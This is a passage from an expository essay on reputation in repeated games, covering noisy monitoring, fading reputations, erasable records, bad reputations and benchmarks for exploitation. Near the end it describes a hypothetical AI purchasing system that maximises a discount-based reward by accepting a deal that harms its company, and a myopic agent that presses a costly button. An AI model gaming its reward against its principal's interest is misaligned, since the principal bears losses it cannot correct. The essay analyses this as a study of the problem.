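2 − 2(1 − δ) × ln 100 / (critical surprise)

When effort is visible, the division again gives 6.6 lost sales. Noise lowers the critical surprise because a customer who wrongly expects low effort half the time still predicts the meals fairly well, and so learns slowly from them.

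| What later customers see | Critical surprise | Most sales lost, on average | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | Guarantee at δ = 0.999 | Best payoff when motives are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort itself | 0.69 | 6.6 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Meals: 90% good after high effort, 50% after low | 0.12 | 40 | 1.21 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| Meals: 67% good after high effort, 33% after low | 0.06 | 81 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 1 |

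So noise makes reputations harder to build. At δ = 0.99 the guarantee in the last row is below 1, which the firm can always earn. But at δ = 0.999 the guarantees in the last two rows are higher than the most the firm could earn if customers knew its motives. In the last row, constant low effort would be the only equilibrium if customers knew those motives. Mailath and Samuelson use that case to show that reputation can matter more when observation is noisy, because it adds more to what the firm could otherwise earn.

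When customers knew the firm's motives, noise lowered its payoff by 0.25 a day, however patient it was, because customers had to punish bad meals. Customers who are unsure of the firm's type also use the meals to estimate what it will do next. If it always exerts high effort, their estimates can be badly wrong only for a limited time.

### Reputations for mixing

A firm with known motives and visible effort could earn at most 2, although committing to high effort slightly more than half the time would earn it almost 2.5.

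The proof of that limit assumed that the game looks the same after every day as it did at the start. This fails when customers are unsure of the firm's type, because its record changes their beliefs. Suppose customers give 1% probability to a type that makes high effort with probability two thirds each day. A firm committed to this mix would earn 2.33. Mailath and Samuelson calculate a critical surprise of about 0.06, so a normal firm that imitates this type can expect to lose up to about 81 premium sales. At δ = 0.999 its guaranteed payoff is about 2.17, more than it can get from a reputation for constant high effort. At δ = 0.99 the 81 lost sales reduce the payoff too much, and a reputation for constant high effort guarantees more.

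The closer the mix is to 50:50, the longer the firm has to wait. For a type that makes high effort on 51% of days, the critical surprise is about 0.0002. Customers would need to watch for thousands of days to tell this type from one that makes high effort exactly half the time, and the same formula allows up to about 23,000 lost sales. The firm would need a discount factor above about 0.999998 to be sure of coming within 0.1 of the 2.49 that this commitment is worth.

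Fudenberg and Levine also found an upper limit. If customers can eventually tell all of the patient player's strategies apart from what they see, then for almost all payoffs the player's best and worst equilibrium payoffs both approach the commitment payoff as the player becomes more patient. This commitment payoff includes random commitments, so the limit for the firm is 2.5. Mailath and Samuelson's version of the lower bound requires customers to give some probability to a wide enough range of mixed types that one of them is always close to the ideal mix. Without such types, constant high effort still guarantees the firm nearly 2.

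### When doubt prevents customers from learning

Every proof so far relies on customers seeing evidence of the firm's effort even on days when they don't trust the firm. This condition holds when both sides choose at the same time, but it can fail when customers move first.

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with the purchase game. A customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if she buys.

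| | Firm's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Customer doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Customer buys, high effort | 1 | 1 |
| Customer buys, low effort | 2 | −1 |

The firm's commitment payoff is 1, which it would earn by binding itself to high effort. Suppose customers think there is a 60% chance that the firm always makes low effort, perhaps because it lacks the skill to do better, a 39% chance that it is normal, and a 1% chance that it always makes high effort. Even if the normal type would make high effort, a customer expects to lose 0.2 by buying. Nobody buys, so nobody sees the firm's effort, and the next customer has the same beliefs. The firm earns 0 forever, however patient it is.

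The same beliefs would do little harm in the product-choice game, because each customer buys something and the firm's effort is visible whichever product she picks. A single day of high effort would rule out the type that always makes low effort.

Levine and Fudenberg had already noted that the theorem must be modified for games in which players don't move at the same time, because different strategies of the patient player can look identical. In the purchase game, as long as nobody buys, a firm that would choose high effort looks the same as one that wouldn't. The modified guarantee is based on the response that is worst for the patient player among those a short-run player could keep making without seeing evidence against it. Here that response is not buying, so the guarantee is 0.

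Moving first doesn't always have this effect. The rivals in the chain-store game also move before the store does, but a rival who doubts that the store will fight enters the market, which gives the store a chance to prove the rival wrong. In the purchase game, a customer who doubts the firm stays away, so the firm never gets that chance.

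## When reputations fade, fail or do harm

The guarantee applies to the firm's average payoff as calculated on the first day, and discounting gives the early days most of the weight. At δ = 0.99, everything after day 500 carries less than 1% of the weight. So a firm could earn nearly its commitment payoff and still eventually lose its reputation, as happens when customers see only noisy signals of its effort.

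### How noise wears a reputation out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, analysed the product-choice game with customers who see a noisy signal of effort, like the restaurant's good and bad meals. They proved that if the firm is the normal type, customers eventually find out and its reputation falls to zero with probability 1, in every equilibrium and at every discount factor below 1.

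The proof assumes that every signal is possible after every action, and that customers can work out a constant level of effort from how often meals are good. It also assumes that the committed type's action has a single best response and is not part of an equilibrium of the game played once. High effort in the product-choice game meets these last two conditions.

The normal firm's reputation cannot settle at 50% instead of falling to zero. To settle there, customers would have to expect the same high effort from normal and committed firms, because otherwise each meal would be evidence of which type they faced and the reputation would keep moving. But if they expect nearly the same effort from both, a bad meal barely changes the reputation. If meals are good 90% of the time after high effort and 50% after low effort, and customers expect a normal firm to make high effort on 99% of days, a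 bad meal lowers the reputation from 50% to 49%. If they expected a normal firm never to make high effort, the same meal would lower it to 17%. As customers become more certain that a normal firm will make high effort, the damage from a bad meal shrinks until it is less than the 1 that the firm saves by cheating. The normal firm then cheats, so customers were wrong to expect the same effort from both.

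No single lapse costs the firm much, but it lapses again and again, and over the years the bad meals add up.

When customers can see a firm's effort, the fear of losing them can keep the firm working hard forever, as it did when they knew its motives. But that fear does not protect a reputation for randomizing between high and low effort, because a day of low effort cannot disprove it. Such a reputation wears out even when customers see every action.

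The payoff theorem and this result take their limits in different orders. Levine and Fudenberg fix the customers' initial doubt and ask how patient the firm has to be. Cripps and colleagues fix the firm's patience and let the days pass, so the reputation eventually becomes too small for that level of patience. With the same meals and δ = 0.99, the guarantee drops from 1.21 at a reputation of 1% to the firm's floor of 1 at about 0.3%. At δ = 0.999, the guarantee reaches that floor only when the reputation falls below one in a trillion trillion, which it does given enough time.

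Once the reputation is gone, play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which customers know the firm's motives. This restaurant's payoff is then between 1 and 1.75. Under a further technical assumption, Cripps and colleagues construct equilibria in which a sufficiently patient firm starts with a long stretch of nearly constant high effort and premium sales, but play very probably ends in low effort and basic sales every day. Early customers do much better than later ones. A follow-up paper, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), shows that reputations also disappear when firms cannot tell what their customers currently believe about them.

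### What keeps a reputation alive

Some businesses seem to profit from their reputations for generations. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the firm's type.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, suppose that the firm may change hands without customers noticing, so customers can never be sure they still face the normal firm they have come to know. As Wolitzky summarises the result, if a new type arrives with probability ρ each period, then after any history the firm's guaranteed payoff is at least what it would have been at the start with a reputation ρ times as large. Say the restaurant changes owners with probability one in 100,000 each day, and 1% of new owners are committed to high effort. The reputation used to calculate the guarantee is then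 one in ten million. With noisy meals and δ = 0.999, the restaurant is still guaranteed about 1.72 from any day onward, compared with 1.92 from the first.

Customers who forget can have a similar effect. Wolitzky describes a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers know only the last few periods and choose how much to trust the firm. The firm gains more from cheating when trust is higher. In equilibrium, trust depends on how long ago the firm last cheated, and it grows just fast enough to leave the firm indifferent between waiting and cheating. When the whole remembered record is clean, the firm cheats as much as it can. Trust then starts to build again, so the firm exploits its reputation at regular intervals without losing it for good.

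Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, found a steadier outcome in the product-choice game. If customers remember enough days, the firm earns exactly its commitment payoff of 2, even if it isn't extremely patient. The number of days needed depends on the customers' initial doubt, and the result holds in all equilibria that follow the same pattern over time and survive small random disturbances to the payoffs. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) also lists competition between long-lived firms among the forces that can sustain a reputation, and counts a model by Harry Pei among those that rely on short memories. Pei's customers know only how many times the firm took each action in the last few periods, not the order.

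### Records that the firm can erase

In all of these models, the firm can influence its record only through its behaviour. Online sellers can also threaten to sue a dissatisfied customer or pay them to delete a review. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) studies a firm that can remove any day's action from its record for less than it costs to supply good quality. Customers see the actions that remain, but they don't know how many are missing or how old the firm is. An honest firm always supplies good quality and never erases anything, while a normal firm does whatever is most profitable.

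Pei shows that a normal firm still works on its reputation, and that after a long enough good record it can expect more than its commitment payoff. But if firms live long enough, the normal firm's payoff at the start is close to the floor in every equilibrium, even if honest firms are very common.

One of Pei's examples has the restaurant's payoffs apart from a constant, so the mechanism is easy to put in numbers. Suppose erasing a day costs ½ and δ is 0.99. A normal firm can cheat, erase the day and stay where it was. It prefers high effort, which costs ½ more, only if one more good review raises its future payoff by at least

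(1 − δ) × ½ / δ ≈ 0.005

A normal firm's payoff can rise by at most 2 in total, from 1 to 3, so it never builds a record of more than about 400 good reviews.

Suppose the average firm survives for 100,000 days and 90% of firms are honest. Almost every honest firm then has a record far longer than 400. If all normal firms kept clean records, a customer who saw a short clean record would think there was only about a 3% chance that the firm was honest, and she would buy basic. For customers to trust short clean records at all, many normal firms have to reveal themselves by leaving evidence of low effort in place. Those firms earn 1 from then on. A normal firm will do this only if keeping its record clean wouldn't earn it more, so a clean record can't be worth much more than 1 at the start.

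The same argument applies to a firm that promises never to erase anything, as long as customers doubt the promise slightly. An honest firm could try hiding part of its record so that short records look less suspicious. In an earlier draft, Pei shows that this fails whenever the share of honest firms is below the confidence level at which customers start to buy premium, which is one half for the restaurant.

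Customers lose very little. They end up about as well off as if they could recognise every normal firm on sight, because normal firms make low effort nearly all the time and customers mostly expect it. Pei cites evidence that 99.3% of eBay reviews are positive although far more than 0.7% of buyers are dissatisfied. That fits a model with erased records, but it would also fit a market in which unhappy buyers rarely leave reviews.

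### Learning from what other customers buy

In many markets, a customer can easily see what her neighbours buy but not how the seller treated them. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, assumed that each customer sees all earlier customers' choices but only the firm's last K actions. For any K and any level of patience, he found equilibria in which the firm earns no more than in its worst one-shot equilibrium.

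The simplest case has K = 1 and two phases. In the distrust phase, a customer buys basic if the firm made low effort the day before. If it made high effort, she buys premium with some small probability. Once anyone buys premium, all later customers can see this, and from then on the firm makes high effort and everyone buys premium.

That small probability has to leave the firm indifferent about effort. If it were larger, the firm would always make high effort, and customers who expected this would all buy premium. For the restaurant, a day of high effort lowers its average payoff by 1 − δ, and the switch to trust raises it by 1, so the probability must be about 1% at δ = 0.99 and 0.1% at δ = 0.999. A firm that makes high effort every day then waits about 100 days for its first premium sale at δ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at δ = 0.999. Because the wait grows as fast as the firm's patience, being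 more patient does not raise the firm's payoff.

With a complete record, the firm could lose only a fixed number of premium sales, however patient it was. In Pei's equilibria, customers still learn from one another's purchases, but they learn more slowly the more patient the firm is. The firm eventually becomes trusted, so it does poorly only in its early years, whereas the reputation that Cripps and colleagues studied benefits the firm early and then disappears.

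A signal about today's product rules out these equilibria if it can appear only when quality is high, even if most customers never see it. Letting customers see ten past actions instead of one does not. When the firm has only two actions, it is guaranteed its commitment payoff in every equilibrium if and only if such a signal exists. A regulator could create such a signal by inspecting a small fraction of products and certifying the good ones, as long as nobody can forge the certificate. Publishing only the names of the bad ones would not work. Pei offers the model as a possible explanation of lasting mistrust in some developing countries' markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder.

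### The honest mechanic whom nobody hires

A firm in Pei's models never earns less than it would without a reputation to build. In Ely and Välimäki's 2003 game, however, a small doubt about a patient player destroys a business that would otherwise have thrived. Sperisen explains how this happens.

Motorists bring their cars to a mechanic one after another. Each car needs either a new engine or a cheap tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to make the right repair, just as the motorist does, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists see all earlier repairs but never learn whether they were necessary.

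Suppose the two problems are equally common. The right repair gives the motorist and a good mechanic a payoff of 1 each, the wrong one gives them −2 each, and both get 0 if the motorist goes elsewhere. If everyone knew the mechanic was good, every motorist would hire her and both sides would get 1 each time.

Suppose motorists think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. A good mechanic who repairs honestly replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that she is bad. A single tune-up proves that she is good. A bad mechanic gives a motorist −½ on average, so even if a good mechanic would repair honestly, a motorist hires her only if the chance that she is bad is at most two thirds. After seven engine replacements in a row, that chance is 56%. After eight it is 72%, and nobody hires her again, so she never gets to do the tune-up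 that would prove she is good.

Consider a good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row, all of which needed it. The eighth car needs a new engine too. If she replaces it, she earns 1 today and nothing afterwards, an average of 1 − δ. If she does an unnecessary tune-up, she loses 2 today, proves that she is good and earns 1 on every later day, an average of

−2(1 − δ) + δ = 3δ − 2

The tune-up is better for a good mechanic if δ is above ¾. A good mechanic that patient gives the eighth motorist a tune-up whatever the car needs, which is wrong half the time and worth −½ to the motorist. Hiring a bad mechanic is also worth −½, so the eighth motorist stays away.

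The mechanic therefore already loses her business after seven replacements. The seventh motorist foresees that the mechanic will face the same temptation and stays away too. The same argument applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, so nobody ever hires her. Sperisen reports that this happens in every equilibrium that is renegotiation-proof, a condition that roughly rules out the two sides giving up a good relationship once everyone knows that the mechanic is good.

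The purchase game also ended with no sales, but there customers gave 60% probability to a bad firm. Here a 1% doubt about the mechanic is enough, because a good mechanic's wish to look good makes her not worth hiring. No motorist will hire her just so that later motorists can learn from the result, because only they would benefit.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies a wider class of games with this problem. In these games, as Pei summarises them, the short-run players can cut off information about the patient player by declining to take part, the signals don't fully separate the patient player's possible actions, and there is some chance that the patient player is a bad committed type. The patient player then earns little in every equilibrium.

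Bad reputations can persist even when motorists forget past repairs, depending on how they forget. In Sperisen's first model, motorists see only a fixed number of recent periods. If that number is large, the market still fails, because motorists who can't see the early repairs see that others stopped hiring and copy them. If it is small, the good mechanic can repair honestly and keep her customers. In his word-of-mouth model, a motorist hears about the last repair with probability λ, the one before with probability λ², and so on. If the mechanic is patient, honest repair is certain when λ is below one third, which means each motorist tells fewer than about 0.5 future customers on average.

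With the same kind of forgetting, the restaurant would make low effort every day if news faded fast enough, as if it had no reputation to protect. This follows from Sperisen's word-of-mouth result, which covers every game in which one action is always best for the patient player today, as low effort is for the restaurant. Forgetting can also protect people from a threatening reputation. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives the example of a carpet seller who may or may not be too stubborn to bargain. The longer he holds out, the more stubborn he seems, unless the buyer can't remember how long she has been at the bazaar.

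### When the opponent is patient too

The mechanic's trouble and the restaurant's success both depend on customers who care only about today. Suppose instead that the same customer comes to the restaurant every night and cares about later dinners. The restaurant puts in high effort every night to build a reputation, while she buys the basic meal.

A short-run customer would soon buy premium, because she only needs to predict today's effort. The regular customer also wants to know what the firm will do after she switches to premium, and she can't learn that from the record because she has never switched. The firm may be committed to high effort whatever she does, or it may make high effort only until she first buys premium and then make low effort forever.

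Let s be the probability she gives to this second kind of firm, and δ her own discount factor. If she keeps buying basic, she earns 2 a night. If she switches, she earns 3 the first night. After that she earns 3 a night from a committed firm and 1 from the other kind, so her average is

3 − 2sδ

She switches only if s is below 1/(2δ). At δ = 0.4 she switches whatever the value of s, but at δ = 0.9 she refuses if s is above 56%. High effort cannot change her mind, because both kinds of firm behave identically as long as she buys basic. Wolitzky uses this kind of suspicion to explain why the 1989 theorem fails against a patient opponent, even if the reputation builder is far more patient.

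He lists several cases in which a much more patient player can build a reputation anyway:

- Schmidt (1993) showed that it can if its commitment action already holds the opponent to her floor, because she then has nothing to lose by responding. A store that always fights leaves its rival with at most 0, which the rival can get by staying out. High effort gives the restaurant's customer far more than her floor, and she could lose it.
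- It can if the opponent sees only noisy signals and every signal is always possible. The noise occasionally shows her how the player reacts to things that would otherwise never happen, so she learns its whole strategy.
- Evans and Thomas (1997) showed that it can if she thinks it might be a type that punishes her for failing to respond.

A reputation for toughness can work on a patient opponent where a reputation for quality fails. Noise wears out reputations among short-run customers but helps establish them with a patient opponent.

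Extra patience doesn't help the restaurant if its customer is equally patient. The restaurant earns 0 instead of 1 each day it makes high effort and she buys basic. If she then bought premium forever, it would be worth waiting up to about 69 days at δ = 0.99, and about 690 at δ = 0.999. But the more patient she is, the more convinced she has to be before she must respond, and Wolitzky notes that the two grow in proportion.

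Cripps and Thomas showed in 1997 that reputations can fail to help even when both players want the same thing. In their game, two equally patient players each earn 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Each is committed to B with a small probability, and each would like to convince the other that it will always choose B. Yet if that probability is small enough and the players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing.

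The patient player's guarantee therefore depends on facing someone who responds to what the patient player is about to do and ignores what it might do later. Myopia makes short-run players easy to persuade with a record of behaviour alone, but being persuaded need not hurt them. A customer who thinks only of tonight's dinner earns 3 a night from a firm that is committed to high effort, while the suspicious regular who refuses to switch earns 2.

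## What it means to exploit a short-run player

The reputation theorems describe what the patient player gains. A restaurant with a reputation for high effort and a store with a reputation for price wars can both earn nearly their commitment payoffs, but the restaurant's customers benefit from its reputation and the store's rivals do not. The theorems therefore don't settle whether the patient player has exploited anyone, which depends on what the short-run player would otherwise have received.

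The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off than she was before and than she was entitled to be. Exploitation can also be mutually beneficial, when both sides gain but the terms are unfair. In an example the entry takes from John Locke, a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. The captain is better off than he would be with no anchor, but £4,900 worse off than at the usual price. Locke judged the sale by the usual price and called it unjust. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in an older version of the entry, expected as many competing conceptions of exploitation as there are theories of fair treatment.

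### Four benchmarks

In a repeated game, there are at least four payoffs with which to compare what a short-run player gets:

- Its guaranteed payoff is the most it can be sure of this round, whatever the other side does. A customer who buys basic gets at least 1, and a rival who stays out of the market gets 0.
- Its one-shot payoff is what it earns in the equilibrium of a single round with no past or future. That is 1 for the customer and ½ for a rival facing a weak store.
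- Its full-information payoff is what it would earn if the patient player could hide neither its motives nor its current choice. That is 3 for a customer who can see the effort before she orders, and ½ for a rival who knows that the store is weak.
- Its pooled payoff is what the whole line of short-run players would average if they acted as one patient player.

A single patient customer's pooled payoff could be anywhere from just over 1 to 3, so she might do worse than short-run customers would.

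Suppose one investor owned all 20 potential rival shops and could commit to opening in every town. A weak store would then have no reason to start a price war, because a war could not keep her out of the next town. With a 1% chance that the store is strong, she would expect 0.99 × ½ − 0.01 × ½ = 0.49 per town. If she can't commit and the store is also unsure about her, the outcome is less clear. Wolitzky describes bargaining models in which two patient players with conflicting aims fight a war of attrition until one gives in.

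The one-shot payoff is the most useful benchmark for harm because it is what the short-run player would get if the patient player had no future to invest in. By this benchmark, a patient player harmfully exploits a short-run player if it earns more than it would in a single round while the short-run player earns less. For example, the motorists who never hire the honest mechanic each lose almost 1 compared with a single round, but the mechanic also loses, so nobody has exploited them.

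### Customers gain and rivals lose

| | Customer | Rival, per town |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payoff | 1 | 0 |
| One-shot payoff | 1 | ½ |
| Full-information payoff | 3 | ½ |
| Pooled payoff | 1 to 3 | 0 to about ½ |
| Actual payoff if the firm always makes high effort | 3 | |
| Actual payoff if the firm mixes effort 50:50 | 1.5 | |
| Actual payoff if the store's reputation deters entry | | 0 |

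A firm that always chooses high effort gives its customers the highest payoff in the game. A firm committed to mixing high and low effort 50:50 keeps 1.5 of the total gain of 2 and leaves them 0.5. Someone who takes the full-information payoff as the fair one could call this mutually beneficial exploitation, but it is not harmful exploitation, because the customers still gain.

Customers can do worse than 1.5 without the firm doing any better. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* works out how rarely a patient firm can make high effort when customers give some probability to a type that always does. The firm has to average at least about 2, because it could get that by imitating the committed type. Suppose that on some days it mixes 50:50 and customers buy premium, which earns it 2.5 on average, and that on the other days it makes low effort and they buy basic, which earns it 1. If q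 is the share of mixing days, then

2.5q + (1 − q) ≥ 2

so q must be at least two thirds. The firm makes high effort on half of those days, or one third of all days. Customers average ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 1, which is about 1.33. For a patient enough firm, any share of high effort from one third to 100% is possible in some equilibrium, counting early days more heavily because of discounting, and no lower share is possible.

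So the theorem guarantees the firm a payoff of 2 but allows customers' payoffs to range from about 1.33 to 3. That difference is mostly waste, since the firm earns about 2 in either case. If the basic product were worth 1 regardless of effort, customers in the worst equilibrium would get only their guaranteed payoff.

The lowest possible share of high effort rises if customers are harder to please. For example, if the government taxes the premium product by ⅓, customers buy it only when high effort is at least two thirds likely, and the lowest share rises from one third to one half. Customers' average payoff in their worst equilibrium is then 1.5 after tax, compared with 1.33 without the tax.

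In the chain-store game, the store earns 2 instead of 0 in each town where its reputation keeps a rival out, and the rival gets 0 instead of ½. By the one-shot benchmark, this is harmful exploitation. It is harder to say whether it is unfair. The encyclopedia notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence, and a rival may have no more right to a share of the market than a chess player has to a win. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) reports that economists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the threat of predatory pricing is credible and whether laws against it are needed. The game also leaves out the shoppers in each town, who might have liked a second shop.

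Subsidising the rivals doesn't necessarily help them. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* considers a version in which the store sets its prices at the same time as the rival decides whether to enter. With the rivals' payoffs above, an entry subsidy of just under ½ makes the store fight almost all the time. A subsidy of more than ½ makes entry profitable even during a price war, so every rival enters and the store stops fighting.

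### The floor under a short-run player

However patient its opponent is, a short-run player with correct beliefs never expects less than its guaranteed payoff. In symbols, that payoff is

g = max over a₂ of [ min over a₁ of u₂(a₁, a₂) ]

where u₂ is the short-run player's payoff, a₂ its own action and a₁ the patient player's. In an equilibrium, as Mailath and Samuelson define it, each short-run player best-responds to its beliefs after every record that can actually arise. One of its options guarantees g, so its best option must be worth at least g. This holds in every round, whereas a patient player may earn less than its floor for a while.

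The floor applies to a short-run player's average payoff over everything she thinks possible, so she can still get less in a particular case. Suppose 60% of restaurants always make high effort and the other 40% will make low effort today. A customer who doesn't know which kind she has found buys premium, which earns her 1.8 on average. If her restaurant is one of the 40%, she gets 0, which is below the floor of 1. But her beliefs were correct, and customers like her average 1.8, which is above it.

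A short-run player with incorrect beliefs can average less than the floor. Trockel gives an example using Selten's original payoffs, in which a rival gets 1 for staying out, 2 if it enters and the store accepts, and 0 if it enters and the store fights. The store gets 5, 2 and 0 in the same cases. Suppose the first seven rivals trust the argument that a rational store will always accept, and the store fights all of them. The next nine rivals stay out. The store has earned 45, already more than the 40 it would have earned by accepting in all 20 towns. The nine who stayed out get their guaranteed payoff of 1. The seven who entered get 0, because they wrongly expected the store to accept.

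### Who bears the loss

The floor protects only one player's own payoff in one round. Players who come later, or anyone the player is acting for, can still lose.

Pei's *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2023) shows how customers who each choose well can leave later customers worse off. The customers see only how many of the last K days the firm put in low effort, and they don't know how long it has been in business. Pei assumes that high effort costs the firm less when the customer buys premium. A patient firm gets at least about its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, but the customers' payoff depends on K.

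Suppose customers remember the last 10 days (K = 10) and the firm makes low effort every tenth day. Each customer sees one day of low effort in the record, so she knows that the firm isn't the committed type. But she thinks there is only about a 10% chance of low effort today. With the restaurant's customer payoffs, she expects 2.7 from premium and 1.9 from basic, so she buys premium. Since nobody punishes the firm, it keeps making low effort every tenth day. If customers remembered only two days and the firm made low effort every second day, they would think low effort was 50% likely and be much more willing to switch to basic. Pei proves that customers get close to their best possible payoff in every equilibrium if and only if K is below some cutoff.

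A customer who refused premium after seeing one bad day would lose 0.8 herself, and any benefit would go to later customers.

In a repeated game, later players have the same payoff floor as earlier ones because everyone plays the same stage game. In practice, an early player can lower the floor for those who follow. For example, an official in her last year in office might sign a thirty-year contract that her successors can't get out of.

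The party that a player acts for, called the principal, may have no guaranteed minimum payoff. Suppose a company uses an AI system to accept or decline suppliers' quotes, and the system's reward is based on the discount it gets on each order. The numbers below are invented.

| | System's reward | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| System declines the quote | 0 | 0 |
| System accepts an ordinary quote | 1 | 1 |
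| System accepts a big discount that ties the company to the supplier for years | 2 | −3 |

A patient supplier offers the big discount because it expects to recover the money later. The system accepts and gets the highest reward available, more than the 1 it could guarantee itself by accepting whatever it was offered. The company loses 3, although it could have guaranteed itself 0 by declining. The system may have read the contract and correctly predicted the company's loss, but its reward didn't depend on that loss.

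This third kind of loss matters most for AI systems because the reward is only a stand-in for what the principal wants. A diner who buys a bad meal also eats it, so she has a reason to choose differently next time, but in the supplier example, training on the same reward would make the system more likely to accept such offers. A human purchasing manager whose bonus depends on discounts has a similar conflict of interest, but she may also worry about her job or care about the company. A system that considered only its current reward would have no such reason to hold back.

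The principal can lose even if the reward measures each round's result perfectly. Suppose the investor with 20 possible shops puts a separate AI system in charge of each one and rewards it for the profit in its own town. The store has a 1% reputation for being strong, so the first 14 systems stay out, which is the right choice for a system that cares only about its own town. At most the last six enter, so the investor earns no more than 3 in total. If she could commit to opening everywhere, she would expect 9.8. Each system that stays out hurts the later ones by leaving the store's reputation intact, and the investor bears all of those losses because she owns every shop.

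### Deception and influence that helps everyone

A patient player can influence short-run players without exploiting them, as a restaurant does when it always makes high effort. A patient player can even steer short-run players for the benefit of society. Such influence counts as exploitation only under a benchmark that also accounts for how the two sides divide the gain.

Deception is different again, because it means causing someone to hold a false belief, which can happen without any loss to that person. A normal restaurant that makes high effort every day may convince its customers that it is probably the committed type, which would work hard even if nobody were watching. The customers are wrong about its motives, but they still get a payoff of 3 a day.

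Exploitation can also happen without deception. In the early towns, a weak store with a 1% reputation doesn't mislead its rivals, who stay out because they correctly expect it to fight.

Trockel's own model removes even the 1% doubt, so every rival knows the store's payoffs exactly. He assumes that each rival decides without knowing what the store will do in that town, as if the store had already chosen its response in secret. The store then loses nothing by planning to fight as long as nobody enters, and in one equilibrium it plans to fight and every rival stays out. Trockel concedes that this isn't very plausible with only a few towns, but argues that it becomes more plausible as the number grows. Each rival gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if the store accepted entry, even though none of them has a false belief about the store.

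## Why an accurate model of the opponent does not protect a myopic player

Trockel's rivals give up half of what they could have earned, and none of them is wrong about the store. It is tempting to think that a myopic player who loses out like this has overlooked something, and that a cleverer one who saw through the patient player's strategy would do better. For a player that cares only about the current round, this is usually wrong. The argument has three premises:

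1. A myopic player plays its best response to what it thinks the patient player will do this round.
2. An accurate model of the patient player makes those probabilities correct.
3. The patient player's record and plans determine what the correct probabilities are.

So a myopic player that learns the patient player's long-term plan will act differently only if the plan changes this round's payoffs or what the player should expect this round. In symbols, it chooses the action a₂ that maximises

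sum over a₁ of p(a₁) × u₂(a₁, a₂)

where p(a₁) is the probability that the patient player takes action a₁ this round. A customer who correctly thinks high effort is 60% likely buys the premium product whether the firm takes pride in its work, fears losing its customers or means to cheat everyone next year. Once she has the 60% right, she has no use for the rest of the story.

### A rival who has read the store's memos

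Suppose a weak store has 20 towns to defend, and its rivals think there is a 1% chance that it is strong. The rival in the third town alone sees the store's accounts and internal memos. It learns that the store would lose 1 by starting a price war and would start one only to frighten the 17 rivals in the remaining towns.

From the memos, this rival now understands the store better than anyone else does, including why it would fight. But those 17 rivals are still unsure about the store, so the store will certainly fight if this rival enters. Entering would earn the rival −½ and staying out earns 0, so it stays out, just as it would have done without the memos.

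*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) models this kind of motive. The established firm always loses money by fighting in a single market, and it could not recover the loss there even if the rival left. It fights to influence what later entrants conclude. To keep an entrant out, the firm only has to push the entrant's return below what the entrant could earn elsewhere.

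They mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against newcomers and IBM's aggressive pricing against makers of compatible equipment. They concede that, in the shipping cases, it is hard to tell whether anyone cut prices to deter later entrants. But a company thinking of entering such an industry doesn't need to know why the earlier price wars happened, because a long history of them is a reason to expect another.

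The rival would decide differently if its payoffs were different. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, entrants differ in what they could earn elsewhere, and those who enter early find the market so lucrative that they enter even though a price war is certain. Reputation also cannot influence a myopic player who has one action that is best whatever the patient player does. This is why the newcomers in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed cheat in every round, and they would do the same if they knew nothing about the patient player.

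Accurate prediction can even benefit the patient player, so one with a settled plan may want its myopic opponents to understand it. In the proof Wolitzky sets out, a patient player that always takes its commitment action falls short of its commitment payoff only while short-run players underestimate the chance of that action. A restaurant that always makes a high effort would therefore lose no premium sales if customers could read its intentions. If a rival wrongly expects the store to accept competition, the rival loses ½ and the store loses 1. A rival who predicts the price war stays out, and both avoid these losses.

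### The button that costs 10 tomorrow

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, gives an example in which perfect foresight makes no difference. An agent can press a button or leave it alone in each of a series of episodes. Pressing it gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. The table shows what happens over 100 episodes to an agent that maximises only its current reward.

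| Episode | Penalty for the previous press | Reward for pressing now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Each of 3 to 100 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| All 100 | −990 | 100 | −890 |

If the agent never pressed, it would earn 0. It could know the whole table before it started and still press every time. In episode 50, for example, it will receive the penalty for episode 49 whatever it does, so it chooses −9 over −10, even though it predicts the consequences correctly.

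An agent with discount factor δ values pressing the button at 1 − 10δ, so a little patience (δ above 0.1) is enough to make it leave the button alone. Better predictions would not help an agent with a discount factor of 0, because it gives future losses no weight, however accurately it predicts them.

The essay's example has no opponent, but we can add one. Suppose a patient party pays the agent 1 for each press and collects 10 from it an episode later. The agent would press even if the party told it these terms. If it presses in each of 100 episodes, the party pays out 100 and collects 990, for a gain of 890. In a single episode with no future, the agent would gain 1 from a press and the party would lose 1. Over the series, the agent averages −8.9 an episode and the party 8.9, so by the one-shot benchmark this is harmful exploitation.

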